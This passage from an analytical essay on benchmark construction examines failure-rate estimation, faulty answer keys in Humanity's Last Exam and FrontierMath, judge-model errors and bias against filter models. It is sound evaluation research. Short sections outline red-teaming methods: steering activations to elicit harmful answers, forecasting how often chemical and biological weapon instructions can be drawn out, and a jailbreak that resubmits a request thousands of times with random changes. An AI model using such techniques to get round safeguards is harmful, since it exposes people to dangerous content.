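A failure found by searching proves that a weakness exists, but not how often it affects ordinary users. The model in the earlier example fails 20% of the items in its weak spot and 0.1% of ordinary requests, so quoting 20% as its error rate would exaggerate it by a factor of 200. Astra's 2.2% error rate on Humanity's First Exam needs the same caution, because it comes from families built around questions that some model had already failed, and people may rarely ask about the letters in neon signs. High scores don't transfer easily either. Rojas (2026) notes in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that doing well on easy questions is little evidence that a model can handle a messy research question or a long coding task.

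A single example of failure is enough to refute the claim that a model never helps with a certain crime, or to give a developer a starting point for a fix. But someone deciding whether a model is good enough for a job, or choosing between two models, needs to know how often the models fail.

A searched set can contribute to such an estimate if the builder knows how common each kind of request is:

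ordinary failure rate = sum over all kinds of request of (share of ordinary use × failure rate)

In the example, this is 0.005 × 0.2 + 0.995 × 0, which again gives one in 1,000. The shares have to come from records of real use, which developers have but outside researchers usually don't.

Angell and colleagues use a related method, importance sampling, to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. They add a fixed vector to the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, then sample from this altered model. They weight each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one.

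Say the original model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.0001, and the altered model gives the same answers 200 times as often. Of 500 samples from the altered model, about ten will be harmful. Each counts as 1/200 of a failure, so the estimate is

10 × (1 ÷ 200) ÷ 500 = 0.0001

Drawing 500 samples from the original model would have given only a 5% chance of seeing any harmful answer. In experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to match its results. Evaluators can therefore test where failures are common and still get an unbiased estimate of how often they normally occur.

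Weighting a whole benchmark this way is harder, because the weights depend on how much more often the search produces an item than ordinary use does. With the altered model, the researchers can calculate this exactly because they have both models' probabilities. But when people or an author model write questions to make a model fail, nobody knows how likely an ordinary user is to ask the same thing.

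Jones and colleagues get more information out of a sample by estimating the probability that a model will fail each request, rather than recording whether it does. They then look at how the highest probabilities grow as the sample gets larger, and extrapolate.

For instance, suppose the riskiest request in 100 produces a harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁴ and the riskiest in 1,000 with probability 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and the method assumes it shrinks by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests. The riskiest request in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 10⁻²·²⁵ (0.6%), and the riskiest in 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁶⁹ (2%).

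The team tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When it used 900 requests to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful for deciding whether a model is safe to release, though a factor of ten in either direction is a wide margin.

These results somewhat weaken the argument for searching, because a tester who measures probabilities instead of counting passes and fails misses fewer rare failures in a sample. But the forecasts depend on the ten riskiest requests in the sample, and they assume that later requests come from the same source. If no request in the sample touches a model's weak spot, the tester can't forecast failures there. The team also prompted a language model to write requests that would draw out dangerous instructions, so the test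 didn't sample ordinary use.

### Skills that drop out of a searched set

Bowman and Dahl have a different objection, which is that keeping only the items a model fails can remove whole skills the benchmark was supposed to test. For example, a reading test might have 400 items on grammar, 400 on vocabulary and 200 on irony. If the filter model fails two grammar items, eight vocabulary items and 90 irony items, the resulting benchmark has 100 items, 90 of them about irony. A later model could get every grammar item wrong and lose only two points.

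Bowman and Dahl call this behaviour mode-seeking rather than mass-covering, because the filter concentrates on the places where one model fails instead of covering the whole task. They want a clear improvement on a benchmark to carry over to any other sound test of the same skill. In the reading test, an improvement would mostly mean that a model had got better at irony.

Humanity's First Exam has its own gaps. Its builders wrote seeds for all 23 abilities, but three abilities, including structural analogies, have no families in the final set. Causal reasoning has only two families, while following strict constraints has 13. The exam also requires failures to look absurd, which favours mistakes people would share on social media over dull ones that may be just as common.

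One remedy is to filter within each skill so that none disappears. BIG-Bench Extra Hard took a similar approach, working task by task. For the reading test, the builder would need many more grammar items that the filter model fails. At a failure rate of two in 400, finding 30 would take about 6,000 candidates. If models no longer make grammar mistakes at all, the builder has to include items they can solve or leave the skill out.

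Bowman and Dahl still see a use for adversarial testing. They suggest using a conventional benchmark for frequent testing and holding occasional adversarial competitions, in which people would try to collect valid failures from each of several models. The competition would measure how hard it was to find failures in each model. The search would target each model's own weaknesses, instead of relying on a fixed set of another model's failures. Nie and colleagues took a similar measurement for ANLI, counting how many tries writers needed to fool each round's model.

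A builder who filters a pool of candidates can make a representative test from the same pool by saving a random sample of the discarded items. The table shows how this would work for the filter model and the three invented models in the example where the builder kept 100 of 1,000 candidates.

| Model | Accuracy on the 100 kept | Accuracy on the 900 discarded | Accuracy on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
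| Filter model | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Model A | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Model B | 20% | 98% | 90% |
| Model C | 60% | 82% | 80% |

The last column is the first score times 0.1 plus the second times 0.9. On the kept items alone, Model C looks much better than Model B. The discarded items show that C has lost abilities the filter model already had, and B has the higher combined score. But the combined score hides B's failure on four in five of the items that were hard for the filter model, so both parts are worth reporting.

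Testing the models on a random sample of 100 of the 900 discarded items would be enough to estimate C's accuracy on those items with a standard error of about four points. The resulting failure rate would describe the candidate pool, and would match the rate in ordinary use only if the candidates resemble the questions people ordinarily ask.

The main extra work is human review. Builders often check answer keys only after filtering, so people may never have checked the keys of discarded items. A fair comparison requires checking the sample of discarded items as carefully as the items that survived the filter. Some of the surviving items will turn out to be faulty questions rather than real model failures.

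## Real difficulty and faulty questions

A question can remain after filtering because it is hard or because it is faulty. A stronger filter model removes more of the valid questions but hardly any of those with wrong answer keys, because correct answers to them are marked wrong. The proportion of faulty questions in the remaining set therefore rises.

### How filtering concentrates errors

Let e be the share of candidates with a wrong key, a the filter model's accuracy on sound items, and b the chance that its answer happens to match a wrong key. Out of all candidates, a share e(1 − b) is faulty and survives, and a share (1 − e)(1 − a) is sound and survives. Therefore

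faulty share after filtering = e(1 − b) ÷ [e(1 − b) + (1 − e)(1 − a)]

The table shows this calculation for 10,000 candidates when e and b are both 5%. The last column gives the share of faulty survivors that reviewers would have to catch to bring the faulty share back to 5%, if they never rejected a sound item.

| Filter model's accuracy on sound items | Faulty survivors | Sound survivors | Faulty share | Reviewers must catch |
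|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 4,750 | 9% | 47% |
| 90% | 475 | 950 | 33% | 89% |
| 99% | 475 | 95 | 83% | 99% |

Stronger filter models require more thorough checking of the answer keys. Fairly casual reviewing is enough with the weakest of these filter models, but with the strongest, reviewers have to find 470 of the 475 faulty items. A team that switches to a stronger filter model without reviewing more carefully will see lower scores, partly because more of its keys are wrong.

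A panel of models has the same effect as one strong model if an item is kept only when all of them fail it. Suppose four models each independently solve half of the sound items. Filtering with all four would leave 41% of the remaining items faulty, compared with 9% for one model. Real models overlap in what they solve, so the increase would be smaller in practice.

The value of b depends on the kind of fault. A competent model will rarely match a key that is wrong because of a slip, such as typing "B" for "C". It is more likely to match a key that repeats a popular misconception, because it may have learned the same misconception. A question with two defensible answers might have a b of around 50%, which would reduce the faulty share in the 90% row from 33% to 21%. Filtering stops concentrating faults only when the model matches wrong keys as often as right ones. Ambiguous items therefore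 also build up, but more slowly, which fits the finding that annotators agree less often on the items that AFLite keeps.

Writing questions with a model in the loop can produce more faulty ones. If a contributor's answer key is wrong, the models appear to fail immediately, and the contributor has no reason to recheck it. Contributors must also complicate sound questions that a model has solved, and each change can introduce a mistake.

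### How many questions in Humanity's Last Exam are faulty?

For Humanity's Last Exam, about 13,000 of the 70,000 logged attempts (19%) got past the models. If 5% of the attempts had a wrong answer key and b was again 5%, about 26% of the questions that reached the reviewers would have been faulty. This estimate is rough because some attempts were revisions of earlier ones.

The reviewers could not easily catch every faulty question. Phan and colleagues didn't expect them to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. Most research-level solutions take longer to check, so the reviewers could judge whether a question looked reasonable but often not whether its answer was right.

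In July 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI systems for scientific research, estimated that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were incorrect or misleading. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI tools to compare the answers with published research. It also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

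Phan and colleagues give a lower estimate, with experts disagreeing with 15.4% of the exam's answers overall. When they reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions in response to the outside audit, the rate was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count. Much of the apparent dispute with FutureHouse may therefore be about how many reviewers must dissent before an answer counts as disputed. Disagreement also doesn't prove that the exam's answer is wrong, because the dissenting expert may be mistaken, particularly on questions this specialised.

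The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, February 2026), covered all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately, several models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the decision. When a question seemed repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections, models proposed more, and the in-house experts chose the final version. They accepted 668 questions as released, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain.

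Many revisions corrected only the worked solution, which has no effect on a model's score, so 73% is not the share of the exam that is faulty. The size of the uncertain group also depends on what the auditors were qualified to check. They limited their repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. They marked the answer as uncertain for roughly two thirds to three quarters of the engineering and humanities questions that didn't pass the first stage.

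The scores give a better idea of how many faults mattered. Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections. Accuracy rose by about 7 to 10 points on the whole set, and by 30 to 40 points on the items whose question or answer they changed. Since the other items stayed the same, dividing the overall gain by the gain on the changed items gives the share of changed items. For Gemini 3 Pro this is 7.78 ÷ 29.94, or 26%. The share is the same for four of the other six models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. So about a quarter of the text-only items had a fault that could affect the score, not counting any among the uncertain ones.

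A model that answered every question correctly would then probably have scored not much above 75% on the original questions. This ceiling is easy to overlook while the best models score 20% or 40%, but it becomes important as they improve.

One of the faulty questions concerns speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model by having a draft model propose words that a target model accepts or rejects. The question asks for the expected acceptance rate when the same model is used as both draft and target. The original answer was "less than 1", on the grounds that different hardware routines produce slightly different numbers. In theory the rate is exactly 1, and anyone who knows the algorithm can work this out. A filter model that answered 1 would have been marked wrong, and a fairly simple question would have been kept as a hard one.

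If this happened often, the corrected items should be easier than the rest. A sound item could get past the models only if it was hard, but an item with a wrong key could get past them at any difficulty. The table compares the two groups for the five models whose figures imply a share of 26%. The last column is calculated from the other scores.

| Model | All text-only items, as released | Changed items, before correction | Changed items, after correction | Unchanged items |
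|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 19% | 49% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 20% | 50% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 14% | 52% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 14% | 48% | 36% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% | 8% | 43% | 24% |

All five models did better on the corrected items than on the unchanged ones, though the difference for Gemini is tiny. The pattern fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The unchanged items include the uncertain ones, some of which probably still have wrong answer keys, and these would lower the scores in the last column.

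The corrections could also favour the models. Models helped flag questions and proposed some of the new answers, and different models often make the same mistake. If an expert accepted a plausible but wrong proposal, most models would score higher. Zhai and colleagues treated the models' answers as evidence for the experts to weigh, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

The auditors also work for Alibaba, whose Qwen models compete with the others on this exam. There is no obvious sign that this influenced the results. Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points, and four of the other six models gained more. An audit by an organisation without its own model would still be more convincing.

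The corrections did not change the order of the seven models, though Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from seven points to five. Nearly every competent model loses the same point when an answer key is wrong, so their scores fall together. Faulty keys therefore matter less for identifying the best model than for measuring how close models are to expert knowledge.

The audit also suggests an easy way to find faulty items. Calibration error measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its accuracy. On the changed items, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections, largely because it had been confident in answers that the original keys counted as wrong. A benchmark builder could therefore start by rechecking items where several strong models confidently give the same answer and the key differs. The recheck is still needed because agreement between models doesn't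 show that the key is wrong.

The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes as a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, 500 test reasoning and 500 test knowledge, and some include images. Models write their own answers, and a judge model checks whether each one is equivalent to the answer key. A set of this size is easier to check well, because the same budget allows two and a half times as much reviewing per question as in the full exam. However, its scores are less precise. At a score of 50%, the standard error is 1.6 points for 1,000 questions and 1.0 for 2,500.

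### Hard problems are also hard to check

Filtering raises the share of faulty questions, which may already be high when the questions are very difficult. One example is FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest ones take days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that the original version had 350 problems, 50 of them in the most difficult tier.

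Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted all the FrontierMath problems. But in May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were right. After human review, Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*). This version has 338 problems, only 12 fewer than before, so Epoch AI seems to have repaired most of the faulty ones instead of dropping them.

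Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, but someone may also have tried them on a model first, which would complicate the comparison with Humanity's Last Exam. In that case, selection may account for part of the 42%. Otherwise, all of it comes from the difficulty of writing and checking such problems. Either way, specialists missed errors in about two problems in five, in a subject where answers are usually either right or wrong.

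In the formula, e (the share of candidate questions with wrong keys) and a (the filter model's accuracy on sound questions) rise together. Builders use strong filter models when they want very hard questions, and question writers make the most mistakes on those. If 20% of the candidates have wrong keys instead of 5%, and the filter model solves 90% of the sound ones, about 70% of the remaining questions are faulty.

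FrontierMath also shows that strong models can help correct faulty questions. When a model solves the problems independently, an expert can concentrate on those where its answer differs from the key.

### When the judge is wrong

Even when an item is sound, a judge model can mark a good answer as a failure, and these mistakes make up a larger share of apparent failures as tested models improve. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 2% of good answers. If the tested model fails 20% of the time, 10,000 answers will produce 1,800 correct flags and 160 false ones, so 8% of the apparent failures are judge mistakes. If the tested model fails only 1% of the time, the same judge will produce 90 correct flags and 198 false ones, so 69% are mistakes.

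*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured this for jailbreak tests, which check whether people can get round a model's safeguards. The researchers ran five jailbreak methods on four open models and used a judge model to flag answers that looked harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of the flagged answers from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. They judged whether the model was trying to comply, not whether the instructions it gave would work.

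Of the flagged answers, 1,437 (22%) were harmful. The study prints the percentages the other way round, with 78% harmful, but it also notes that labels became rarer towards the harmful end of the scale, which agrees with the counts. If the counts are right, the judge was wrong about nearly four in five apparent failures.

The researchers then tested four other judges on a balanced selection of these answers, half of them harmful. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance, which is the "coin flip" of the title. However, the test is itself adversarial, because every harmless answer in it had already misled one judge, and judges tend to make the same mistakes. One of the four judges was right on only 17% of the answers that the other three all got wrong. The same judges would probably do much better on an ordinary mix of answers, most of which are plain refusals. The study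 shows that a judge's flags need checking, but its accuracy figures don't describe how judges perform in general.

False alarms also add up over many attempts. One of the five methods repeats a request up to 10,000 times with small random changes and counts a single flag as success. On one model, this method appeared to be the most effective, but it came last once the researchers multiplied each method's success rate by the share of its flags that people had confirmed. AdversaBench carries the same risk on a smaller scale, because its author model keeps rewriting a prompt until a judge reports a failure.

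Using more judges doesn't solve this, because on some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request before concluding that the model has failed. They also offer a smaller benchmark with 41 of the 100 kinds of request, on which judges are more reliable. The judges' average accuracy there is still only 70%, and leaving out requests that are difficult to judge narrows what the benchmark covers.

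### Hard for models but not for people

Human performance can help separate difficult questions from faulty ones. If skilled people answer a question correctly and models don't, the answer key is probably right and the models are missing something. If the key is wrong, skilled people will be marked wrong too. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measure called AdvScore in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*

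It builds on item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams. The theory estimates a skill β for each person or model, and a difficulty θ and a sharpness γ for each item, from the pattern of right and wrong answers:

probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−γ(β − θ)))

Someone whose skill equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If γ is large, that chance rises steeply with skill. If γ is near zero, skill makes little difference, which is often a sign of an ambiguous question. For example, "What is a capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the American state, and knowing more geography doesn't reveal which one the writer meant.

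AdvScore combines three quantities. The margin μ is the probability that a skilled person answers correctly minus the probability that a skilled model does, where "skilled" means above average for the group. The disagreement δ is the average spread in the probability of success among the most skilled people. The last quantity, κ, rewards items that distinguish well between levels of skill, and works out to 1 − exp(−γ). The score of an item is

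AdvScore = μ ÷ (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

If a skilled person has an 80% chance of answering correctly and a skilled model 50%, with δ = 0.1 and γ = 2, the score is 0.3 ÷ 1.1 × 1.86, or about 0.51. Raising δ, the disagreement among experts, to 0.4 only lowers the score to 0.40. Because δ can't exceed 0.5, even complete disagreement reduces the score by no more than a third. The margin between people and models therefore provides most of the protection against faulty items, because it shrinks towards zero when people fail as often as models.

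Sung and colleagues applied the measure to four datasets, using answers from ten models and more than 9,000 from people.

| Dataset | Kind of item | Margin | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | Questions people wrote to fool models | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | Quiz questions people wrote to fool models | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | Statements to check against facts | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | Two-step general-knowledge questions | −0.12 | −0.21 |

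The models did better than people on the last two, so these no longer count as adversarial by this definition. The team built AdvQA and used AdvScore to reward its writers, so its first place is unsurprising.

The approach suits questions that ordinary people can answer. Kelly and colleagues used a simple version of it when they kept only seed questions that at least three of four raters had answered correctly. The approach is harder to apply to expert questions, because an item that everyone fails has a margin close to zero whether its key is wrong or nobody who tried it knew enough. To tell these cases apart, a builder needs people who can solve the item, and for many questions in Humanity's Last Exam there may be only a few of them.

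The time required is also very different. Having five mathematicians spend five hours each on every one of FrontierMath's 338 problems would take 8,450 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person. The theory also measures skill on a single scale, which doesn't capture the main difference between a chemist and a historian, so each field would need its own group of people and its own estimates.

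Even with enough experts, AdvScore misjudges sound questions once models outperform those experts. If the best model solves a sound problem 60% of the time and specialists solve it 40% of the time, the problem has a negative margin, but it is still useful for comparing models. AdvScore can identify items on which people outperform models, which are a narrower group than items with correct answer keys.

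A more practical check for expert questions is to have another specialist solve each one without seeing the key, as a second writer did for SimpleQA. The filter model with 90% accuracy left 950 sound and 475 faulty items. If the specialist solves 70% of the sound items and matches the wrong key on 5% of the faulty ones, keeping only the items where the specialist's answer agrees with the key leaves 665 sound and 24 faulty items. The faulty share falls from 33% to 3%. The check also discards 285 sound questions, probably including many of the hardest, unless a third expert settles the disagreements. After a filter model with 99% accuracy, the same check would still leave a faulty share of 26%.

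## Bias against the model used as the filter

When the answer key is wrong on a question, nearly every good model loses the same point. Filtering is less fair, because the finished benchmark contains only questions that the filter model got wrong. In the thousand-candidate example, the filter model scored zero while an equally accurate model scored 90%.

Some of those failures were random, and the filter model would solve the same items on another try. Other items are hard for that model in particular, so it will keep failing them while other models solve them. Items that are hard for every model make the benchmark difficult but not unfair.

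### Bad luck and lasting weakness

Let p be the filter model's chance of solving an item, and suppose one failure is enough to keep the item. The item then survives with probability 1 − p. If the model takes the finished benchmark again, its expected score is

retest score = E[p(1 − p)] ÷ E[1 − p]

where E means the average over all candidates. The top of the fraction is the share of candidates that the model fails at first and solves on the retest. The bottom is the share it fails at first.

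Suppose the filter model has a 90% chance of solving each of 500 candidate items and a 10% chance of solving each of another 500, so that it solves about 50% of the pool. After the items it solves are removed, about 50 of the easier items and 450 of the harder ones remain. On a retest, the model solves about 45 from each group, or 18% of the remaining items. An equally able model with unrelated errors still scores about 50%, because the remaining items are a random half of the pool for that model.

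The formula can also be written as

retest score = average p − (variance of p ÷ (1 − average p))

The variance measures how much p differs between items. Here it is 0.16, and dividing it by 0.5 gives 0.32, the 32-point fall. If the model had a 50% chance on every item, the variance would be zero and the retest score would stay at 50%, because every failure would have been due to chance. If it always solved half of the items and never solved the rest, it would score zero on the retest.

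For another model, with chance q of solving an item, the expected score is

average q − (covariance of p and q ÷ (1 − average p))

The covariance is large when the same items are easy for both models, so the filter also lowers the scores of models that resemble the filter model. The table adds a model whose easy and hard items match the filter model's 80% of the time.

| Failures needed to keep an item | Filter model | Model that agrees on 80% of items | Model with unrelated errors |
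|---|---|---|---|
| None (no filter) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One | 18% | 31% | 50% |
| Four | 10% | 26% | 50% |

The last row keeps an item only if the filter model fails it four times, so it replaces 1 − p with (1 − p)⁴. Only one in 10,000 of the easier items is kept, compared with 66% of the harder ones. Requiring four failures therefore removes nearly all the effect of bad luck, but it also widens the gap between the filter model and the unrelated one from 32 points to 40, which makes the comparison less fair.

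A real model's chance of answering an item correctly is often somewhere between 0 and 1. To find benchmarks suitable for tracking changes between model versions, *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) ran three models ten times on 30 items from each of eleven candidate benchmarks. In the three benchmarks it chose, at least one model was right between 10% and 90% of the time on 35% or more of the items. Other benchmarks may well have fewer such items, because the study selected for them.

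Selecting cases based on a few attempts can greatly exaggerate a weakness. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) reanalysed SkillsBench, which compares AI agents' results with and without added "skills". The reanalysis selected cases where the skills seemed to make an agent worse. The average loss was 56.2 points in the trials used to select them, but only 9.9 points in trials held back for checking. More than four fifths of the apparent loss was therefore luck, but the rest was probably real, because the 95% interval for the held-back trials was a loss of 2.7 to 16.8 points.

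### Low scores on Humanity's Last Exam

When Humanity's Last Exam was released, the models used to filter its questions scored a little above zero on it. The table gives results on the text-only questions, which all eight models were tested on.

| Used as a filter | Accuracy | Not used as a filter | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.3% | Grok 2 | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6% |
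| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | DeepSeek-R1 | 8.5% |
| o1 | 7.8% | o3-mini | 13.4% |

Phan and colleagues attribute the non-zero scores to noise in the models' answers, and the retest formula shows how that can happen. With a score of about 8%, o1 could have an 8% chance of answering each question correctly, or it could solve 16% of the questions half of the time and never solve the others. A single retest can't distinguish these cases, but several attempts per question could.

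Noise may not be the only cause. About 24% of the questions are multiple choice, and the platform accepted those even if one model had answered correctly. If at most one of six models got each of these questions right, their average score across all questions could still reach about 4% without any noise. The judge also changed from GPT-4o during filtering to o3-mini at release, so some answers may have been marked wrong the first time and right the second.

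The scores don't measure how much filtering lowered the filter models' results. OpenAI's o3-mini, which wasn't a filter, scored much higher than o1, which was. Its lead was largest in mathematics (18.6% against 7.4%) and physics (15.3% against 6.9%), while o1 was ahead in the humanities. Perhaps o3-mini is better at mathematics, or perhaps the filter had removed the mathematics questions that o1 could answer. Telling these explanations apart would require both models' scores on the original candidate questions. Models that weren't filters also scored low, which suggests that most of the difficulty wasn't specific to the filter models.

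### Eighteen filter models and four datasets

Phang and colleagues could measure the bias more directly because they filtered the same four datasets with each of 18 models. The models had 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters and included versions of BERT, RoBERTa and the stronger DeBERTa. Each model supplied the vectors for AFLite, which removes the items that simple classifiers predict correctly. Two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, test natural language inference, and the other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

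The team changed AFLite so that the simple classifiers learned only from training items, then applied the same removal rule to a separate set of evaluation items. To produce the vectors, they fine-tuned each model on a small part of the training data (10% for MNLI and SNLI, and 5,000 examples for the other two datasets). They trained the copies they tested separately, on the full training sets. Random variation in training one copy therefore can't explain why a model did badly on items filtered with its own vectors. They also averaged the results over three fine-tuning runs and three AFLite runs.

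Stronger filter models generally produced harder test sets for all the models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest version of DeBERTa. Guessing gives about 33%. Scores on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA fell less, and most models stayed far above chance. On three of the datasets, however, a few of the weakest models did slightly better as the filter got stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on rules of thumb. A weak filter may keep the items that break those rules, while a strong filter solves and removes them.

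The models' ranking also depended on which model was used as the filter, even leaving aside the cases in which a model was tested on data it had been used to filter. The ranking changed most on MNLI and SNLI. On the other two datasets, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order varied.

When the filter and the tested model were built on the same pretrained model, the tested model usually fell several places in the ranking. The weakest models had little or no room to fall, and no model rose.

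Filtering also favoured items on which people disagreed. Five crowdworkers had labelled each MNLI and SNLI evaluation item, and at least three had to agree for the item to be included. Agreement on the surviving items fell as the filter model got stronger. The items AFLite removed in its first round had high agreement whichever model was the filter. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the disputed items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggest collecting more labels for such items and testing whether models can predict how people's answers split, because plain accuracy counts only the majority label as correct, even when the vote was three to two.

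Phang and colleagues found similar signs in two datasets that people had written with a model in the loop. On the second and third rounds of ANLI, most models scored near chance, but RoBERTa-Large, the adversary model in those rounds, scored clearly below it. Random guessing would have scored higher, so the low score must partly reflect how people chose the items. Phang and colleagues trained their copy of RoBERTa only on MNLI and SNLI, while the original adversaries were also trained on earlier ANLI rounds, so at least some of the weakness carried over to a differently trained copy. On AdversarialQA, questions written against stronger models were harder for all models, with some sign of an extra disadvantage for the adversary. Only two of the 18 models had served as adversaries in these datasets, so this evidence is much more limited than the AFLite results.

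### Are the unstable rankings just noise?

Phang and colleagues offer another explanation for the unstable rankings. A strong filter leaves mostly items on which models perform close to chance, so their scores are close together and a few lucky guesses can change the ranking.

This is plausible because the scores were close together. With the strongest filters on MNLI and SNLI, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45%, so models next to each other in the ranking were an average of 0.6 points apart. If 1,000 items survived filtering, each score would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. The top of the original ranking was also somewhat uncertain, since the best four models on the full MNLI set were within 0.6 points of each other.

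Rankings also become unstable when scores bunch together for other reasons. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judge models on three benchmarks, using a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. On one benchmark, neighbouring judges were only 0.6 points apart on average, and small differences moved judges many places. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks with results for 173 models and agents. They repeatedly drew smaller samples of tasks, ranked the entries again, and estimated that each of the two tied leaders had only about a 30% chance of coming first. The benchmark couldn't reliably separate the thirteen entries in the leading group.

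Adversarial answer options can also add noise. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) found that a language model with 410 million parameters showed about three times as much variation per item on HellaSwag as on MMLU, after adjusting for difficulty. The paper suggests this happens because the model gives HellaSwag's wrong endings almost as much probability as the right one, so small differences between training runs can change its choice.

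Near-chance scores probably explain much of the disorder in the rankings on MNLI and SNLI, but the drop in rank when models were used as their own filters doesn't look like noise. Random changes in order would have moved some of the weaker models up, and none of the 18 rose.

### How much carries over to current models

The effect sizes on MNLI are a poor guide to what a current filter would do. AFLite used the internal vectors of models trained for one task, whereas today's builders usually keep the questions that a general-purpose model fails. Many benchmarks also require a free answer rather than one of three labels, so scores can fall much closer to zero.

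The retest formula still applies, because it requires only that a model's chance of success vary between items. A current filter model could be at a greater disadvantage than those in the AFLite experiments, because the model being tested is often the same one that did the filtering.

TruthfulQA provides a rough estimate of this bias for GPT-3, its filter model, which was over 100 times larger than any of the 18 models. In the earlier comparison, GPT-3 lost 0.14 on the filtered questions and the other four models lost 0.05 on average, a difference of about 0.09. The real bias may be larger, because Lin and colleagues also used what they had learned about fooling GPT-3 to write the unfiltered questions.

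A more recent check compared two filters but didn't measure the effect on scores. In *DRBENCHER*, Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a model with public weights, to write and filter questions that require a model to identify something from clues, look up figures about it and do a calculation. They then filtered the same candidates with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The gpt-oss-120b filter kept 113 questions, the Maverick filter kept 193, and 89 survived both.

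Lee and colleagues emphasise that 79% of the questions that gpt-oss kept also survived the Llama filter. They conclude that the choice of filter sets the difficulty and doesn't determine which questions are valid. But only 46% of the questions that Llama kept survived the gpt-oss filter, so the two benchmarks would differ considerably. They didn't compare the tested models' scores on the two sets, so the check can't show whether the models would rank differently.

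One result on the main benchmark is consistent with a bias against models related to the filter. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered about 11% of the questions correctly, compared with 18% for Llama 4 Maverick and 20% for Claude Opus 4.6, yet it identified the right subject more often than Llama did. GPT-5.2 may have shared some of gpt-oss's weaknesses, or it may have been worse at finding exact figures. With only one OpenAI model in the results, either explanation is possible.

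Other recent work found more stable rankings. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) used models to build tests of whether AI-written code is secure, then built 40 more scenarios with a completely different set of models. The rank correlation between the two versions was above 0.9. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested four models on news questions containing a false detail. Scores ranged from 88% to 96% on ordinary questions and from 19% to 70% on those with a false detail, but the order stayed broadly the same. These results suggest that changing the builder or making questions harder needn't upset a ranking, but neither study used one of the tested models to decide which questions to keep.

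The bias reverses if builders keep the items a model solves. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) checked the answers to its problems by keeping those that GPT-5 could solve. The paper predicts that this would favour GPT-5's family in any evaluation, but it made the problems for training and didn't measure the effect. In the example with chances of 0.9 and 0.1, keeping only the items the model solved in a single attempt would raise its expected retest score from 50% to 82%.

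### What reduces the bias

Using several filter models spreads the disadvantage among them, but the result depends on the rule for keeping items. Suppose two filter models have unrelated errors and the same chances as in the example. If the benchmark keeps only items that both models fail, it keeps 25% of the candidates. Each filter model then scores 18% on a retest, just as a single filter model would, while a model outside the panel whose errors are unrelated to theirs still scores 50%. If the benchmark keeps items that at least one of the two models fails, each scores 39%, but the benchmark keeps 75% of the candidates.

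Phang and colleagues also suggest running AFLite with a mixed panel of models, or giving different weights to subsets filtered by different models. They point out that this takes more computation and wouldn't fix the excess of disputed items, which appeared with every filter.

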